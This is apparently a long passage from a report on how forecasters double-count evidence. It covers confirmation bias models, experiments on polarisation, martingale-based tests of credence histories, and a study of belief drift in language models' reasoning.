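Carlsmith's change of mind about AI shows how the test can split a single revision into parts. He had put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that highly capable AI systems would be feasible by then at 65%. He noticed that these figures implied about 92% confidence of avoiding catastrophe even if such systems became feasible. This inference was new, and it gave him a good reason to re-examine the figures. But he decided that 5% was too low because he expected to be much more frightened than a 5% risk would warrant when he faced such machines. That expectation is a weaker reason for a change, since imagining a frightening situation can make it seem more probable. Carlsmith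 considers this problem, noting that a person with a fear of flying knows her estimate of a crash will go up once she is on board, but shouldn't raise it in advance. He still trusts his future self on AI, who will have seen more of the evidence.

People can cheat on this test, since a clever person can nearly always name something new. The test is also too strict for experts who notice patterns they can't put into words. And a first estimate may have been careless, and the analyst shouldn't defend it just because she can't point to a new premise. If she returns to the question on several days and her old figure seems wrong each time, she can replace it and record the change as a correction. But she mustn't treat the correction as evidence and multiply the old figure by it.

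### Holding part of the evidence in mind

Some changes in a person's estimate come from neither a new reason nor a mistake. Carlsmith has described days when he can't see how AI could go well, and others when the argument for catastrophe seems oddly specific to him. The researcher Katja Grace suggested to him that people can hold only some of their evidence in mind at once. Different considerations come to mind on different days, and the estimate changes with them.

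A small model shows how large such swings could be. Suppose an analyst starts from 2% and knows eight independent facts. Four are alarming, with a likelihood ratio of 3 each, and four are reassuring, with a likelihood ratio of 1/3 each. They cancel, so her credence should stay at 2%. But she can think about only four at a time, and which four come to mind is random.

| Facts she recalls | Share of days | Her estimate that day |
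|---|---|---|
| Four alarming | 1.4% | 62% |
| Three alarming, one reassuring | 23% | 16% |
| Two of each | 51% | 2% |
| One alarming, three reassuring | 23% | 0.2% |
| Four reassuring | 1.4% | 0.03% |

On almost half of all days her estimate is wrong by a factor of about eight or more, although the evidence never changes. A Bayesian who could keep all of it in mind would not swing like this. Averaging her daily estimates gives 5.5%, which is nearly three times too high, because a probability near zero has much more room to rise than to fall. Averaging the logarithms of her odds gives the correct 2% here only because the facts cancel out. If most of them were alarming, that average would be too low, because each fact would be missing from half of her estimates.

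Recall becomes more dangerous when combined with rehearsal. Suppose three alarming facts come to mind on Monday and her estimate is 16%. If the same facts come to mind on Tuesday and she updates on them again, starting from Monday's figure, her estimate rises to 62% even though she has read nothing new.

Grace's suggestion is a hypothesis, and nobody has measured how much of the variation in real estimates it explains. Mood could also change how heavily a person weighs the facts she does remember. In either case, the analyst can work out her estimate from the full record, whatever her mood. If the result still feels far too low, she should identify the fact that makes it feel that way and check whether it is in the record. She should change the estimate only if the fact is missing from the record and her prior doesn't already reflect it, because only then is it evidence she hasn't counted.

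## When a belief shapes how new evidence is read

An analyst can double-count even when the evidence is new, if she uses her existing belief to decide what happened. For example, a radar station may report an object that could be a test missile or a weather balloon. If she already thinks the neighbouring state is hostile, she may log a missile test and then take it as further evidence that the state is hostile. Unlike in rehearsal, she is counting her own prior again.

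A few such readings can change a credence greatly. Suppose she learns of ten incidents, with likelihood ratios invented for illustration. Three clearly suggest hostility, with a ratio of 2 each, and three clearly suggest the opposite, with a ratio of 1/2 each. The other four are ambiguous, meaning they are equally probable whether or not the state is hostile, so their ratio is 1. The clear incidents cancel, so if she starts at 60% she should stay there. If she instead reads all four ambiguous incidents as hostile, with a ratio of 2 each, she multiplies her odds by 16 and reaches 96%. A colleague who starts at 40% and reads the same four as harmless, with a ratio of 1/2 each, falls to 4%.

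It is reasonable to guess what an ambiguous incident was. Suppose two thirds of a hostile state's incidents are hostile acts, compared with one third of a peaceful state's, which gives the ratio of 2. If she is 60% sure that the state is hostile, she should think there is a 53% chance that an ambiguous incident was a hostile act (0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3). Even if she is 96% sure, that chance is only 65%. Her mistake is to round the guess up to a certainty and then use it to update the belief it came from. The rounding causes most of the error. If she counted the incident as 53% of a hostile act and 47% of a harmless one, she would multiply her odds by about 1.05, which is still wrong but much closer to the correct factor of 1.

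### Models of confirmatory bias

*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models a person who receives a long series of signals about which of two hypotheses is true. Whenever a signal contradicts the hypothesis she currently favours, there is a fixed chance that she misreads it as support. She doesn't know she does this, and applies Bayes' rule correctly to the signals she thinks she saw.

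Someone who misreads contrary evidence as support becomes overconfident, and the hypothesis she favours may even be more likely false than true. Suppose she starts at 60%, each signal has a likelihood ratio of 2 or 1/2, and she misreads half of the contrary signals. If she favours the same hypothesis throughout and records five signals for it and four against, she arrives at 75%. An observer who knew about her habit would realise that she had probably misread about as many contrary signals as she recorded correctly. He should conclude from the same starting point and record that her hypothesis has only a 22% chance of being true.

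Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2019), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, suggest a reason for such misreading. In their model, some signals are ambiguous, and the person has a limited memory. She interprets each ambiguous signal as support for whatever she currently thinks more likely, then remembers only the interpretation. They call this double updating.

In their example, two people see the same ten signals in the same order. Hypothesis A is true. Three signals favour A, two favour its rival and five are ambiguous. Each clear signal has a two-in-three chance of favouring the true hypothesis.

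| | Starts at 75% for A | Starts at 25% for A |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the ambiguous signals | 86% | 40% |
| Reads them in line with current belief | 99.5% | 2% |

Both people should have moved slightly towards the truth, but one of them became almost certain of the wrong answer.

Further evidence may not rescue someone who has settled on the wrong hypothesis. Suppose a fraction $\pi$ of signals are ambiguous and each clear signal is right with probability $p$. A person who favours the wrong hypothesis records support for it whenever a signal is ambiguous, and also when a clear signal happens to be wrong. Support for the error therefore makes up $\pi + (1-\pi)(1-p)$ of her record. This is more than half if

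$$\pi > \frac{p - \tfrac{1}{2}}{p}$$

The threshold is 25% if clear signals are right two times in three, and 44% if they are right nine times in ten. Above the threshold, her belief tends to drift further from the truth as evidence accumulates, although a lucky run of clear signals can still correct it. The same threshold applies to Rabin and Schrag's model, with the chance of misreading a contrary signal in place of $\pi$.

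In the example, half the signals are ambiguous on average. If the signals continue forever, the person who started at 25% has a 78% chance of becoming certain of the wrong answer, compared with about 2% for the person who started at 75%. Someone who ignored the ambiguous signals would eventually reach the right answer from either starting point.

The order of the evidence also matters, which it never does under Bayes' rule. Someone who starts 60% confident in A and sees the ten signals from the example in their original order, beginning with one that favours A, ends at 99%. If she sees the two contrary signals first, then the ambiguous ones, then the three favourable ones, she ends at 9%. The correct answer is 75% in both cases.

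Fryer and colleagues point out that guessing is sensible when someone has to act at once. An officer watching the radar can't wait for certainty, so he should act on whichever interpretation is more probable. He goes wrong only if he later treats that interpretation as something he observed. In the model, a person who can't remember which signals were ambiguous does better in the long run if she interprets them at random at first and follows her belief only after she has learned more. A simpler option for someone who can keep written records is to note that the signal was ambiguous.

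A version of the model for numerical estimates, such as how many false alarms a system produces each year, has a milder outcome. The person first shifts each new reading towards her current estimate, then averages the shifted reading with that estimate. If her prior starts with the same weight as one reading, it should have 10% of the total weight after nine readings, but it has 55%, and its share never falls below half. Her estimate settles between her prior and the truth, and early readings count for more than later ones.

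### Experiments on double updating

Fryer and colleagues recruited 608 people online and asked them, on scales from −8 to 8, whether human activity is warming the climate and whether the death penalty deters murder. Participants then read six summaries of real research on each topic. Pilot readers had rated two of the six as strongly in favour, two as strongly against and two as in between. Participants rated what each summary showed, without being able to look back at it, and then stated their beliefs again.

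Their ratings leaned slightly towards what they already believed. For studies that supported human-caused warming, the estimates imply that people at opposite ends of the belief scale differed by about two points. The average rating was 5.4, so even a committed sceptic would usually have recognised these studies as supportive.

A lean of this kind is compatible with Bayes' rule, but movement towards the extremes after reading evidence that was neutral on average is harder to explain. On each topic, 33% of participants finished further from the group's average final belief than they had started, and 55% did so on at least one topic. Measured by distance from the middle of the scale, the figures were 23% for climate change, 31% for the death penalty and 46% for at least one of the two. Some of this movement must be chance, since few people would choose the same point on such a scale twice.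 The spread of beliefs grew significantly for climate change but not for the death penalty. The experiment therefore supports double updating in some people, but most didn't polarise on a given topic.

People seemed to exaggerate studies that agreed with them but read opposing studies fairly accurately, whereas the model predicts a bias toward their existing belief in both cases. Fryer and colleagues warn that they may have had too few participants to be sure of this pattern.

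In *Updating Prior Beliefs Based on Ambiguous Evidence*, Dewitt, Lagnado and Fenton (2018) used a task closer to the analyst's. They told 255 people that two nations had each tested six missiles, and that one nation had succeeded once and the other four times. Another missile then exploded successfully on the border between them, and nobody could tell which nation had launched it. Participants said whether this changed their view of each nation's skill.

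Either nation could have launched the missile, so both estimates should rise. These are the most common answers from the group that got no further questions before answering.

| Change in estimated skill | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Raised only the stronger nation's | 35% |
| Changed neither | 21% |
| Raised both equally | 14% |
| Raised both, the stronger nation's more | 12.5% |

Dewitt and colleagues treat equal rises as correct and the answer in the last row as double updating. That is right when the two records are mirror images, as in their explanatory example of two successes in six and four in six. But for the records they showed participants, their assumption that every success rate was equally likely beforehand implies that the estimates should rise by about 2.4 points for the weaker nation and 3.0 for the stronger. Participants who raised the stronger nation's estimate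 slightly more may therefore have been right.

The most common answer was to raise only the stronger nation's estimate, which is clearly a mistake. Other groups first had to say who had probably launched the missile. In one of them, participants gave the stronger nation a 78% chance on average, close to the 80% implied by the past records. In the two groups that gave probabilities, only one person claimed to be certain, yet roughly a third then raised only the stronger nation's estimate, as if they knew it was responsible. Across all the groups, six people explained that this nation now had five successes in seven attempts, which treats their guess about who launched the missile as a fact.

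Choices about money show a similar pattern. In *Learning and Confirmation Bias*, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018) studied how first impressions affect what people will pay financial advisers. Almost two thirds of participants made choices that fitted a model of limited memory, in which people use unclear signals to confirm their current beliefs. This fit doesn't prove that participants reasoned this way.

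### Trapped priors

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander proposed a stronger version of the idea in *Trapped priors as a basic problem of rationality* (2021). He argues that the brain combines raw experience with expectations, and people notice only the result. Someone with a severe fear of dogs may spend an hour with a calm, friendly dog and still be terrified. They then remember another terrifying dog, so an experience that should have reduced their fear increases it. Alexander calls such a belief a trapped prior and suggests that political beliefs can become trapped in the same way.

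A strong prior alone doesn't stop a belief from responding to evidence. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure that a state is hostile, then sees ten independent conciliatory gestures, each half as likely from a hostile state as from a non-hostile one. Her credence should fall to about 49%. It can stay near 99.9% only if she misjudges the gestures, for example by treating each one as a trick and counting the trick as further proof of hostility.

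The evidence for trapped priors is mostly indirect. Alexander cites the treatment of people who fear dogs. Therapists start with pictures and work up to real dogs, because being locked in a room with a large dog tends not to help. This fits the hypothesis, but a person may also learn little because they are too frightened to notice what the dog does. Alexander allows for this, and thinks strong emotion makes trapping worse by reducing how much raw experience gets through.

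Alexander also cites a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed evidence and both became surer of their views. It had only 48 participants, all students with strong opinions. Fryer and colleagues ran a larger study without selecting people for strong opinions, and on each topic most participants didn't become more extreme. Beliefs may still become trapped in people who are frightened or deeply committed, as some people who work on catastrophic risks are. Alexander doubts that priors reach a point where no evidence could move them, and calls for a reliable way to measure how strong a prior is, without which it is hard to tell a trapped belief from a well-supported one.

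### When a prior should affect the reading

Two people can read the same evidence in opposite ways without either making a mistake. Suppose a ministry announces that its missile-warning system is sound, and two analysts each start with a 50% credence that it has a fault. One thinks the ministry is honest and would announce this 90% of the time if the system were sound and 30% if it were faulty. The other thinks the ministry mostly issues reassurance when something has gone wrong, so she expects the announcement 20% of the time if the system is sound and 60% if it is faulty. The first analyst's credence in a fault should fall to 25%, and the second's should rise to 75%.

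Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp argue in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014) that such cases can be rational. If two people agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, Bayes' rule can't move them in opposite directions. But it can if the evidence also depends on another factor they disagree about, such as the ministry's honesty. An experimenter who asks only about the main question may then mistake reasonable updating for bias. For the same reason, Fryer and colleagues say their results can't rule out Bayesian reasoning with a richer set of background beliefs.

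How likely someone already thinks a claim is can also affect how much they trust its source. Suppose an informant is equally likely to be careful (right 90% of the time) or careless (right 50% of the time), and he reports that a state has a secret weapons programme. An analyst who already thought the programme was 80% likely to exist should now put the chance that he is careful at 60%, while one who thought it was 20% likely should put that chance at 34%. Both are right to judge the informant partly by how plausible they find his report.

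However, his report has the same likelihood ratio for both analysts. Averaged over the two kinds of informant, he would report a real programme 70% of the time and an imaginary one 30% of the time, a ratio of 2.3. The first analyst should therefore move from 80% to 90%, and the second from 20% to 37%. If the first analyst then gives his report more weight because she now thinks he is probably careful, she counts her prior twice. The second analyst makes the same mistake if she uses her new distrust of him to discount the report further. Both can use their revised opinions of him when he reports on something else.

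Baccini and Hartmann (2022), in *The Myside Bias in Argument Evaluation*, offer a more generous defence. They model a person who gives arguments for her own side too much weight. In terms of this report's likelihood ratio, written $L$, someone with credence $b$ in a claim perceives

$$L' = L \times \frac{b^{\gamma} + (1-b)^{\gamma}}{2(1-b)^{\gamma}}$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the bias. At 50% she reads arguments correctly. With $\gamma = 1/2$, a person at 80% perceives a worthless argument, with a true ratio of 1, as having a ratio of 1.5. A person at 20% perceives the same argument as having a ratio of 0.75.

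Baccini and Hartmann show that the extra factor can be rational if the argument also makes the person notice that the claim fits her background beliefs, since that fit can be separate evidence. This works when she hadn't noticed the fit before. But if those background beliefs are the reason she was at 80%, multiplying by 1.5 counts them again, and she will repeat the mistake with every further argument. (Whether people really judge arguments this way is also disputed. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people can accept good arguments against their own views.)

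Thomas Kelly defends another kind of polarisation in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008). People look harder for flaws in evidence they dislike, and the flaws they find may be real. Someone who finds a good alternative explanation for a study has learned something and shouldn't ignore it. But if she knows she searches only one side, she should allow for the flaws she would have found on the other. Suppose there are ten studies for her view, each with an apparent ratio of 2, and ten against it, each with an apparent ratio of 1/2, and half of each set are worthless. If she finds all five bad studies against her view and never checks those in favour, she multiplies her odds by 32 when she should leave them unchanged.

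### Recording ambiguous events

Entries in the evidence record should describe observations, so the analyst should log the radar object's speed, height and path, and put her interpretation ("missile" or "balloon") in a separate column. If someone later finds pieces of a balloon, she can correct the interpretation and recalculate.

Many participants in the missile experiment gave a sensible probability and then ignored it, so adding a probability to the interpretation isn't enough. It is safer for the analyst to choose a ratio for each possible result before she learns which one occurred. Before the next radar report, for example, she might assign a ratio of 2 to a confirmed missile test, 1/2 to a confirmed balloon and 1 to an unidentified object.

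An analyst shouldn't assume that ambiguous results always have a likelihood ratio of 1. If hostile states disguise their tests, unidentified objects will be more common near them. Suppose 30% of radar reports near a hostile state are unidentifiable, compared with 20% near a peaceful one. Each unidentifiable report then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of hostility, and ignoring it would discard evidence. Fryer and colleagues assume in their model that ambiguity is equally common under both hypotheses, and an analyst has to check that assumption in each case.

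Setting the ratios in advance also exposes the common error of reading evidence against a belief as support for it. A result can support a claim only if its absence would count against the claim. Suppose an analyst suspects an AI system of scheming and takes its good behaviour in a test as a sign that it is hiding something. She would then have to count bad behaviour as evidence against scheming, which she surely wouldn't do. If a scheming system would pass the test 95% of the time and an honest one 98%, a pass has a ratio of 0.97 for scheming. She can reasonably treat the pass as almost uninformative, but not as evidence of scheming.

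When she can't set the ratios in advance, she can ask someone with a different prior to classify the events. He should see the original reports, because her summary may already contain her interpretation. If possible, she should remove the state's name and mix in reports about other states, so that his opinion of the state doesn't influence him. Using two people with opposite views is better still. She can treat an incident as clearly hostile if both call it hostile, and should use the ratio for an ambiguous incident if they disagree. They may still share an assumption that misleads them both, and they will recognise a famous incident whatever she removes.

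Near misses need particular care because people on both sides of a debate can read them as support for their view. In 1991, Scott Plous found that supporters of nuclear power who read about a breakdown focused on the safeguards that had worked, while opponents focused on the fact that the breakdown had happened. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur then underestimate the danger and take more risks.

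The analyst can avoid choosing between these readings by estimating the probability of the whole event, a close call that ends safely. Suppose a dangerous warning system has a close call in 30% of years, and 20% of its close calls end in disaster. A safe system has a close call in 10% of years, and 2% of those end in disaster. The chance of a close call that ends safely in a given year is 24% for the dangerous system and 9.8% for the safe one, a ratio of about 2.4. The close call alone would give a ratio of 3, which the safe ending lowers a little. With these numbers, a near miss should make both supporters and opponents of the system more worried about it.

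## Testing a history of credences for double-counting

Choosing likelihood ratios in advance prevents some mistakes, but an analyst who has been estimating the risk of nuclear war for a year may still have counted some evidence twice. She can check for this in her evidence record and her past credences.

### Removing one origin

To test her history of credences for double-counting, a forecaster removes one original source of evidence and everything derived from it, then recalculates her odds of catastrophe. The factor by which the odds change is the weight she actually gave that source, which she can compare with the weight she meant to give it.

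Suppose the record now has five entries (with invented numbers).

| Entry | Likelihood ratio | Descends from the memo? |
|---|---|---|
| The leaked memo | 4 | Yes |
| An engineer found the fault on his own | 4 | No |
| Two governments reopened a hotline | 1/4 | No |
| A former official warned about the system | 2 | Yes, he had read the memo |
| A think tank raised its risk rating | 1.5 | Yes, it cites the official |

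The ratios multiply to 12, which takes her from 2% to 20%. If she removes the entries for the memo, the official and the think tank, the other two cancel and she is back at 2%. The memo therefore multiplies her odds by 12, although she meant it to multiply them by 4. If the official and the think tank know nothing beyond the memo, her credence should be 7.5%. If she thinks the official's judgement deserves a further ratio of 1.2, her credence should be 8.9%.

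If her prior already reflects the memo, she has to remove the memo's influence from the prior too. She should also recheck any entry whose ratio she lowered because it overlapped with the memo, since that entry counts for more once the memo is removed.

Someone without a record of her past credences can try a rough version of the test by imagining that the memo was a forgery. If she thinks her estimate would fall only from 20% to 15%, the memo is multiplying her odds by just 1.4. That may be because she never gave it much weight, but if she remembers it as her main reason for worry, its copies are probably still raising her estimate.

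This check works only for copies she has traced. If she doesn't know that an article relies on the memo, she will leave the article in the record when she removes the memo. Her past credences may show signs of such a copy even if she never finds it.

### What later credences should average

A Bayesian's present credence equals the average of the credences she expects to hold later. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. To derive it, let $E_1, \ldots, E_n$ be the possible results of an inquiry, exactly one of which will occur. After result $E_i$, her credence in a claim $H$ will be $P(H \mid E_i)$. Weighting each possible credence by the probability of its result gives

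$$\sum_i P(E_i)\,P(H \mid E_i) = \sum_i P(H \text{ and } E_i) = P(H)$$

The first step uses the definition of conditional probability, and the second adds up all the ways in which $H$ can be true.

In the earlier example, an analyst gives a secret weapons programme a 10% chance and is about to hear from an informant. The informant would report a programme 80% of the time if there is one and 20% of the time if there isn't, so the chance that he reports one is 26%. If he does, her credence will rise to 31%. Otherwise it will fall to 2.7%. The weighted average is 0.26 × 31% + 0.74 × 2.7%, or 10%.

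She can predict the direction of this change, since her credence has a 74% chance of falling. Carlsmith points out that people often mistakenly think a Bayesian should never know which way she will move. The rule only requires the likely small falls to balance the unlikely large rises.

Double-counting breaks the balance. Suppose a second informant always repeats what the first one said, but she treats him as independent. Two positive reports would bring her to 64% and two negative ones to 0.7%, so her later credence would average 17%. She could calculate this before hearing either report, and if she expects to average 17% later, either her current 10% or her plan for updating is wrong.

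### Limits on rises and swings

The martingale property limits how often a credence can rise a long way. Suppose a credence of 5% had a 60% chance of reaching 10% at some point. If we stopped tracking it when it reached 10%, its average final value would be at least 60% of 10%, or 6%, but the martingale property requires that average to be 5%. In general, the chance that a credence will ever reach $x$ times its present value is at most $1/x$, so it has at most a 50% chance of ever doubling and at most a 10% chance of ever rising tenfold.

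These limits are strict for very low estimates. Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 5 million should give at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that she will ever put it at 1 in 500. The same applies to very high estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 99.99% should give at most a 1% chance that she will ever lower it to 99%.

The rule is often easier to use in reverse. A person's credence today must be at least the probability of any future event multiplied by the credence she would have after it. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that a leading journal will publish a strong argument for AI catastrophe, and that this would raise her credence to 5%, she can't consistently have a credence below 0.5% now.

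Repeated swings are also improbable. A credence of 20% has at most a 2/3 chance of ever reaching 30%. A credence of 30% has at most a 7/8 chance of ever falling back to 20%, because the probability that the claim is false would have to rise from 70% to 80%. Each cycle has a probability of at most about 58%, and ten cycles have a probability of less than 0.5%. An analyst with such a history is probably reacting to something other than new evidence, such as which facts she happens to remember that day. She has to choose the two levels before looking at her history, though, because almost any fluctuating history crosses some pair of levels surprisingly often.

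### Comparing movement with certainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) turns the martingale property into a test that doesn't require knowing what evidence a person saw. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in her credence $p$. Her uncertainty at any moment is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at 50% and zero when she is certain. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

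The proof is short. If her credence goes from $p$ to $q$, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

$$(q-p)^2 - \big[p(1-p) - q(1-q)\big] = (2p-1)(p-q)$$

Since $q$ equals $p$ on average, the right-hand side averages zero. The same is true of every later step, and so of the whole history. If she eventually learns the answer, her uncertainty ends at zero, so her expected total movement is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is her first credence.

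In the informant example, double-counting the copied report produces an average movement of 0.044 and an average fall in uncertainty of 0.025. Her credence moves about 76% more than it should for the certainty she gains.

Now take an analyst whose estimates over five months are 10%, 20%, 10%, 20% and 10%. Each change is 0.1, so her total movement is 4 × 0.01, or 0.04. Her uncertainty is 0.09 at both the start and the end, so it hasn't fallen.

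This history proves very little, although it looks bad. The limits on swings allow a Bayesian to follow such a path up to 20% of the time. If war never comes and she ends at zero, her total movement will be only 0.05, less than the 0.09 expected of someone who starts at 10%. In a 2019 draft of the article, Augenblick and Rabin calculate that a single history starting at 10% must have a movement above 1.64 to reject Bayesian updating with 95% confidence. The analyst would have to go back and forth between 10% and 20% more than 80 times to reach that total. Augenblick and Rabin describe these limits as conservative, so a sharper test would require fewer round trips.

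The test works better on many histories combined. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using its main version only when the total movement is at least 3, which would take 75 histories like this one. The analyst can collect data faster from short-term questions that resolve. A question that starts at 30% should produce a movement of 0.21 on average, so about 15 of them would be enough.

Passing the test with so few histories would be only weak evidence against double-counting. In simulations, the test detected people who gave each signal 1.2 times its proper weight (as an exponent on the likelihood ratio) in 23% of samples of 30 histories and 62% of samples of 100. It detected nearly everyone who gave signals 1.5 times their proper weight. Counting every report twice gives it double weight, so the test should detect that habit easily but could well miss an occasional duplicate.

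### Results from real forecasters

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' credences moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Forecasters whose credences moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to have this problem in the second half, with a correlation of 0.23 overall and 0.71 among those who made more forecasts than average. Excess movement therefore seems to be a lasting habit, and an analyst who finds it in her short-term forecasts has some reason to suspect it in her estimates of the probability of catastrophe too.

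The same test found about 5% too much movement in sports betting prices, or about 1% without the smallest trades, and 7% too little in a baseball website's automatic predictions. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) applied the test to Americans' expectations about their wages and found more than five times as much movement as the fall in uncertainty could justify.

These results don't show how much of the excess comes from double-counting. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Someone who follows the daily news about nuclear tensions sees mostly weak evidence, so her credence could move too much even if she counted each item only once. It could also move too much if she forgot part of what she already knew.

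Careless reporting also adds movement. If each stated credence includes random error with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the error adds $2\sigma^2$ of movement per revision on average. If an analyst's weekly figures have a random error of 3 percentage points, this adds about 0.094 over a year, which is more than a credence of 10% should move in its entire history. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that their forecasters' errors would have needed a standard deviation of about 13 points near 50% to explain the whole excess, which they consider implausible. They also argue that the test should flag people whose real beliefs fluctuate this much.

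Someone who double-counts in two ways might even pass the test, because the errors can offset each other. Counting new reports twice produces too much movement. But counting earlier evidence again at every update, as in rehearsal, gives the prior too much weight and usually produces too little movement. In the simulations, overweighting new signals by 15% raised movement to 16% above the correct amount, while overweighting the prior by 15% lowered it to 13% below.

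Frequent changes are not suspicious in themselves. Thomas Kwa's forum post *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* uses the same mathematics to show that a credence starting at 50% and moving one percentage point at a time takes 2,500 steps on average to reach 0% or 100%. Starting from 10%, it takes 900 steps, or one or two a week if the evidence arrives evenly over ten years.

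A commenter called Lawrence replied with a model in which hardly any evidence arrives early. In it, catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening in the next ten years, is equally likely in any week, and comes without warning. The credence typically changes by only about a tenth of a percentage point a week. Both agreed that the right amount of movement depends on when the evidence arrives, and that nobody should aim for a quota of revisions.

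### Predictable rises

In 2021, Carlsmith published a 5% estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI, calculated from six premises, and he more than doubled it soon afterwards. By the 1/x limit, he should have given such an increase at most a 50% chance in 2021. A Bayesian's estimate could double nearly half the time, so the increase doesn't show that he made a mistake. Carlsmith thinks he may have received enough worrying evidence in between to justify the change, but also that he may have been wrong at first.

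He raised the figure after noticing how little risk it implied if highly capable AI were built. He is more suspicious of a later change in his gut feeling. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but he still became more worried when he used the improved ones. Raising an estimate when expected progress arrives counts that progress twice if the earlier estimate already included it, but corrects an omission if it didn't. Both cases look the same on a graph of the estimates, so only a record of what went into the earlier one could distinguish them.

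If an analyst gives an event a probability of $r$, seeing it can multiply her credence in any claim by at most $1/r$, so the more she expected the event, the less it can raise her credence. Suppose she is 80% sure that the next AI model will continue the current trend and puts the risk of losing control over AI at 5%. If the model arrives on trend, her estimate can rise to at most 6.25%, and that much only if she had thought loss of control impossible unless the trend continued. If she jumps to 15%, she is either correcting her old estimate or counting the trend again.

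Some predictable rises in credence are correct, as in an example Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace. A boat is going down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. They have an 80% chance of seeing no sign, which would raise the risk to 10%. Seeing the sign would lower it to zero. The average is still 8%, although the passengers should expect to become more worried and should also expect to survive.

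Someone who thinks advanced AI will probably arrive and will probably be safe may be in the same position. As its arrival becomes more certain, her estimate of the probability of catastrophe should rise, then fall once the AI turns out to be safe. This pattern depends on her being unable to learn earlier how dangerous the AI is, just as the passengers can't hear the size of the waterfall from a mile away. The rise should also be limited. A passenger who sees no sign and jumps from 8% to 50% must have learned something else about the waterfall, changed her mind about how many waterfalls are deadly, or made a mistake.

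Carlsmith warns against using these rules to defend an old number. If someone realises that her estimate of 0.1% was careless and that 10% is right, she should move to 10%, even though her earlier self should have thought such a change very unlikely.

### Whether to "update all the way"

The forum post *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* argues that when a person's credence has risen steadily for years, jumping straight to where the trend is heading is often a mistake, because a steady rise can be balanced by a small chance of a large fall.

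Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance that researchers will find a way to make advanced AI safe within ten years, with an 8% chance in each year, and that catastrophe follows if they don't. The risk starts at 20%. After one year without a solution, it is 21.7%. After five, it is 33%, and after nine, 71%. A forecaster who reported these figures would have been right not to go to 100% earlier, even though a plot of them only rises. In every year there was some chance of a discovery that would have taken the risk to zero, and the rise when no discovery came was exactly large enough to balance that chance.

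The advice is right in other cases, such as the post's example of someone who thinks one specific obstacle prevents dangerous AI. If that obstacle disappears, she should make the whole change to her credence at once instead of a little at a time.

One commenter on the post described a third possibility, in which the person's credence is already too high. She hears several acquaintances say they have come to believe a claim, but never hears why. If they all found the same evidence at different times, she may raise her credence repeatedly for the same reason. Suppose she starts at 2% and gives each of six announcements a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which takes her to 19%. She then learns that all six read the same technical paper, and decides that the paper and their endorsements together deserve a ratio of 3. She should lower her credence to 5.8%, whereas following the trend would raise it above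 19%.

The three cases can produce the same rising line. To tell them apart, she has to check whether the entries behind each step have separate origins, and whether she was also open to evidence that would have lowered her estimate.

### Predictable drift in language models

A person seldom records enough credences for a good test, but researchers can have an AI model reason about hundreds of questions. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models move further towards their first opinion as they reason. The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4, and newer models have since surpassed them all.

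The models answered forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, judged contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a machine learning conference should accept research papers. Each model reasoned step by step in one condition and debated a copy of itself in another. GPT-4o then read the reasoning and gave a probability for the answer at the start and after each step.

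He and colleagues fitted a straight line to the changes:

$$\text{change in credence} = \beta_1 \times \text{earlier credence} + \beta_0 + \text{error}$$

The slope $\beta_1$ is the Martingale Score. For a Bayesian it should be zero, because the earlier credence shouldn't predict the change. A positive score means that high credences tend to rise relative to low ones, so the model becomes more committed to its first view.

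With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and instructions.

| Task | Average score, step-by-step reasoning | Extra gap per step between credences that start 20 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 0.7 points |
| Paper decisions | 0.086 | 1.7 points |
| Contested opinions | 0.103 | 2.1 points |

These drifts are small, but they can add up. If the forecasting slope stayed the same for ten steps, two credences 20 points apart would end up 29 points apart. Telling the models to question their own views barely changed the average score, which was 0.072 compared with 0.075 for no instruction. Debate did better on the forecasting questions, where none of its 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

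The drift was associated with worse forecasts. He and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. For step-by-step forecasting, their fitted line gave a Brier score slightly below 0.25 at a Martingale Score of zero and above 0.25 at a Martingale Score of 0.04. This counts against the most charitable explanation, that the models start too cautiously and become more confident as they work out the answer, because their forecasts should then improve. But this is only a correlation across models and instructions, and something else about a setup could cause both the drift and the worse forecasts. The study didn't establish the same link for paper acceptance decisions, perhaps because acceptance is a noisy measure of a paper's quality.

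The way the study measured credences is also a problem. GPT-4o, the judge, was told to give its own probability as an independent observer, so the drift may partly reflect how it responds to one-sided reasoning. Two human evaluators largely agreed with GPT-4o (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72), but they read the same reasoning and could have responded to it in the same way. Purely random errors in the first probability can't explain the result, because they would push the slope below zero.

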